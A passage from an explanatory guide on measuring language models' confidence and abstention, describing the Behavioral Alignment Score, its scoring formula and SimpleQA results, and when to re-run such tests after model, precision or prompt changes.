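The number of labeled questions also matters. In Moon's test of a 7-billion-parameter model at the 75% threshold, this approach scored below zero with 100 labeled questions and above zero with 200. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that a few dozen labeled questions may not be enough.

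### Scoring confidence across many penalties

Sometimes the penalty for errors isn't known or varies from one user to another. For these cases, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose the Behavioral Alignment Score. It is calculated by applying every possible threshold, from 0 to 100%, to the model's stated confidence, with the matching penalty for errors. At each threshold, the answer counts only if the confidence is high enough. The score is the average over all thresholds.

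If *s* is the stated confidence as a fraction, a correct answer scores *s* and a wrong answer scores *s* + ln(1 − *s*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.75 | −0.64 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |

A model gets the highest expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If 75% of its answers are correct, it averages about 0.40 by always reporting 75% confidence, but −0.16 by always reporting 99%. Always reporting zero confidence, which corresponds to leaving everything blank, scores 0.

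The score can expose problems that don't show up in the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues found a gap of about 68 percentage points for Llama 3.3 and 69 for Mistral Medium. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama's confidence was close to 100% on more of its wrong answers.

This sensitivity can also distort a small test. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes that one near-certain error can dominate the result. A wrong answer with 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, where an error still scores −8.2. The standard version gives half its weight to thresholds below 50%, which are too lenient for most contract work. A weighted version can emphasize higher thresholds.

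The Behavioral Alignment Score measures stated confidence and doesn't use the model's own blanks, so you can't use it to find which of the four prompts leaves the right fields blank. It can help you choose a model or a way of asking for confidence when code will apply the threshold. But adjusting confidence on labeled data can improve the score without making the model much more useful. With 50 labeled questions, Wu and colleagues raised GPT-oss-120B's score on SimpleQA from −0.66 to about 0, which is no better than leaving everything blank.

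### When to test again

It is worth recording the exact model version, the settings and the full prompt, and repeating the test when any of them changes. A change in how a service runs the same model can also affect the score. When Moon ran one model with its numbers stored at lower precision, which saves memory, the model's score fell by 0.024 points per question at the 75% threshold. That drop is twice the average gain from applying the threshold in code rather than leaving every answer blank.

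Additions to the prompt need testing too, even if they are unrelated to uncertainty. Moon trained a model to abstain according to a stated threshold, and at 75% it answered about 1% of questions. With the line "Keep your reply to a few words" added to the prompt, it answered more than 90%.
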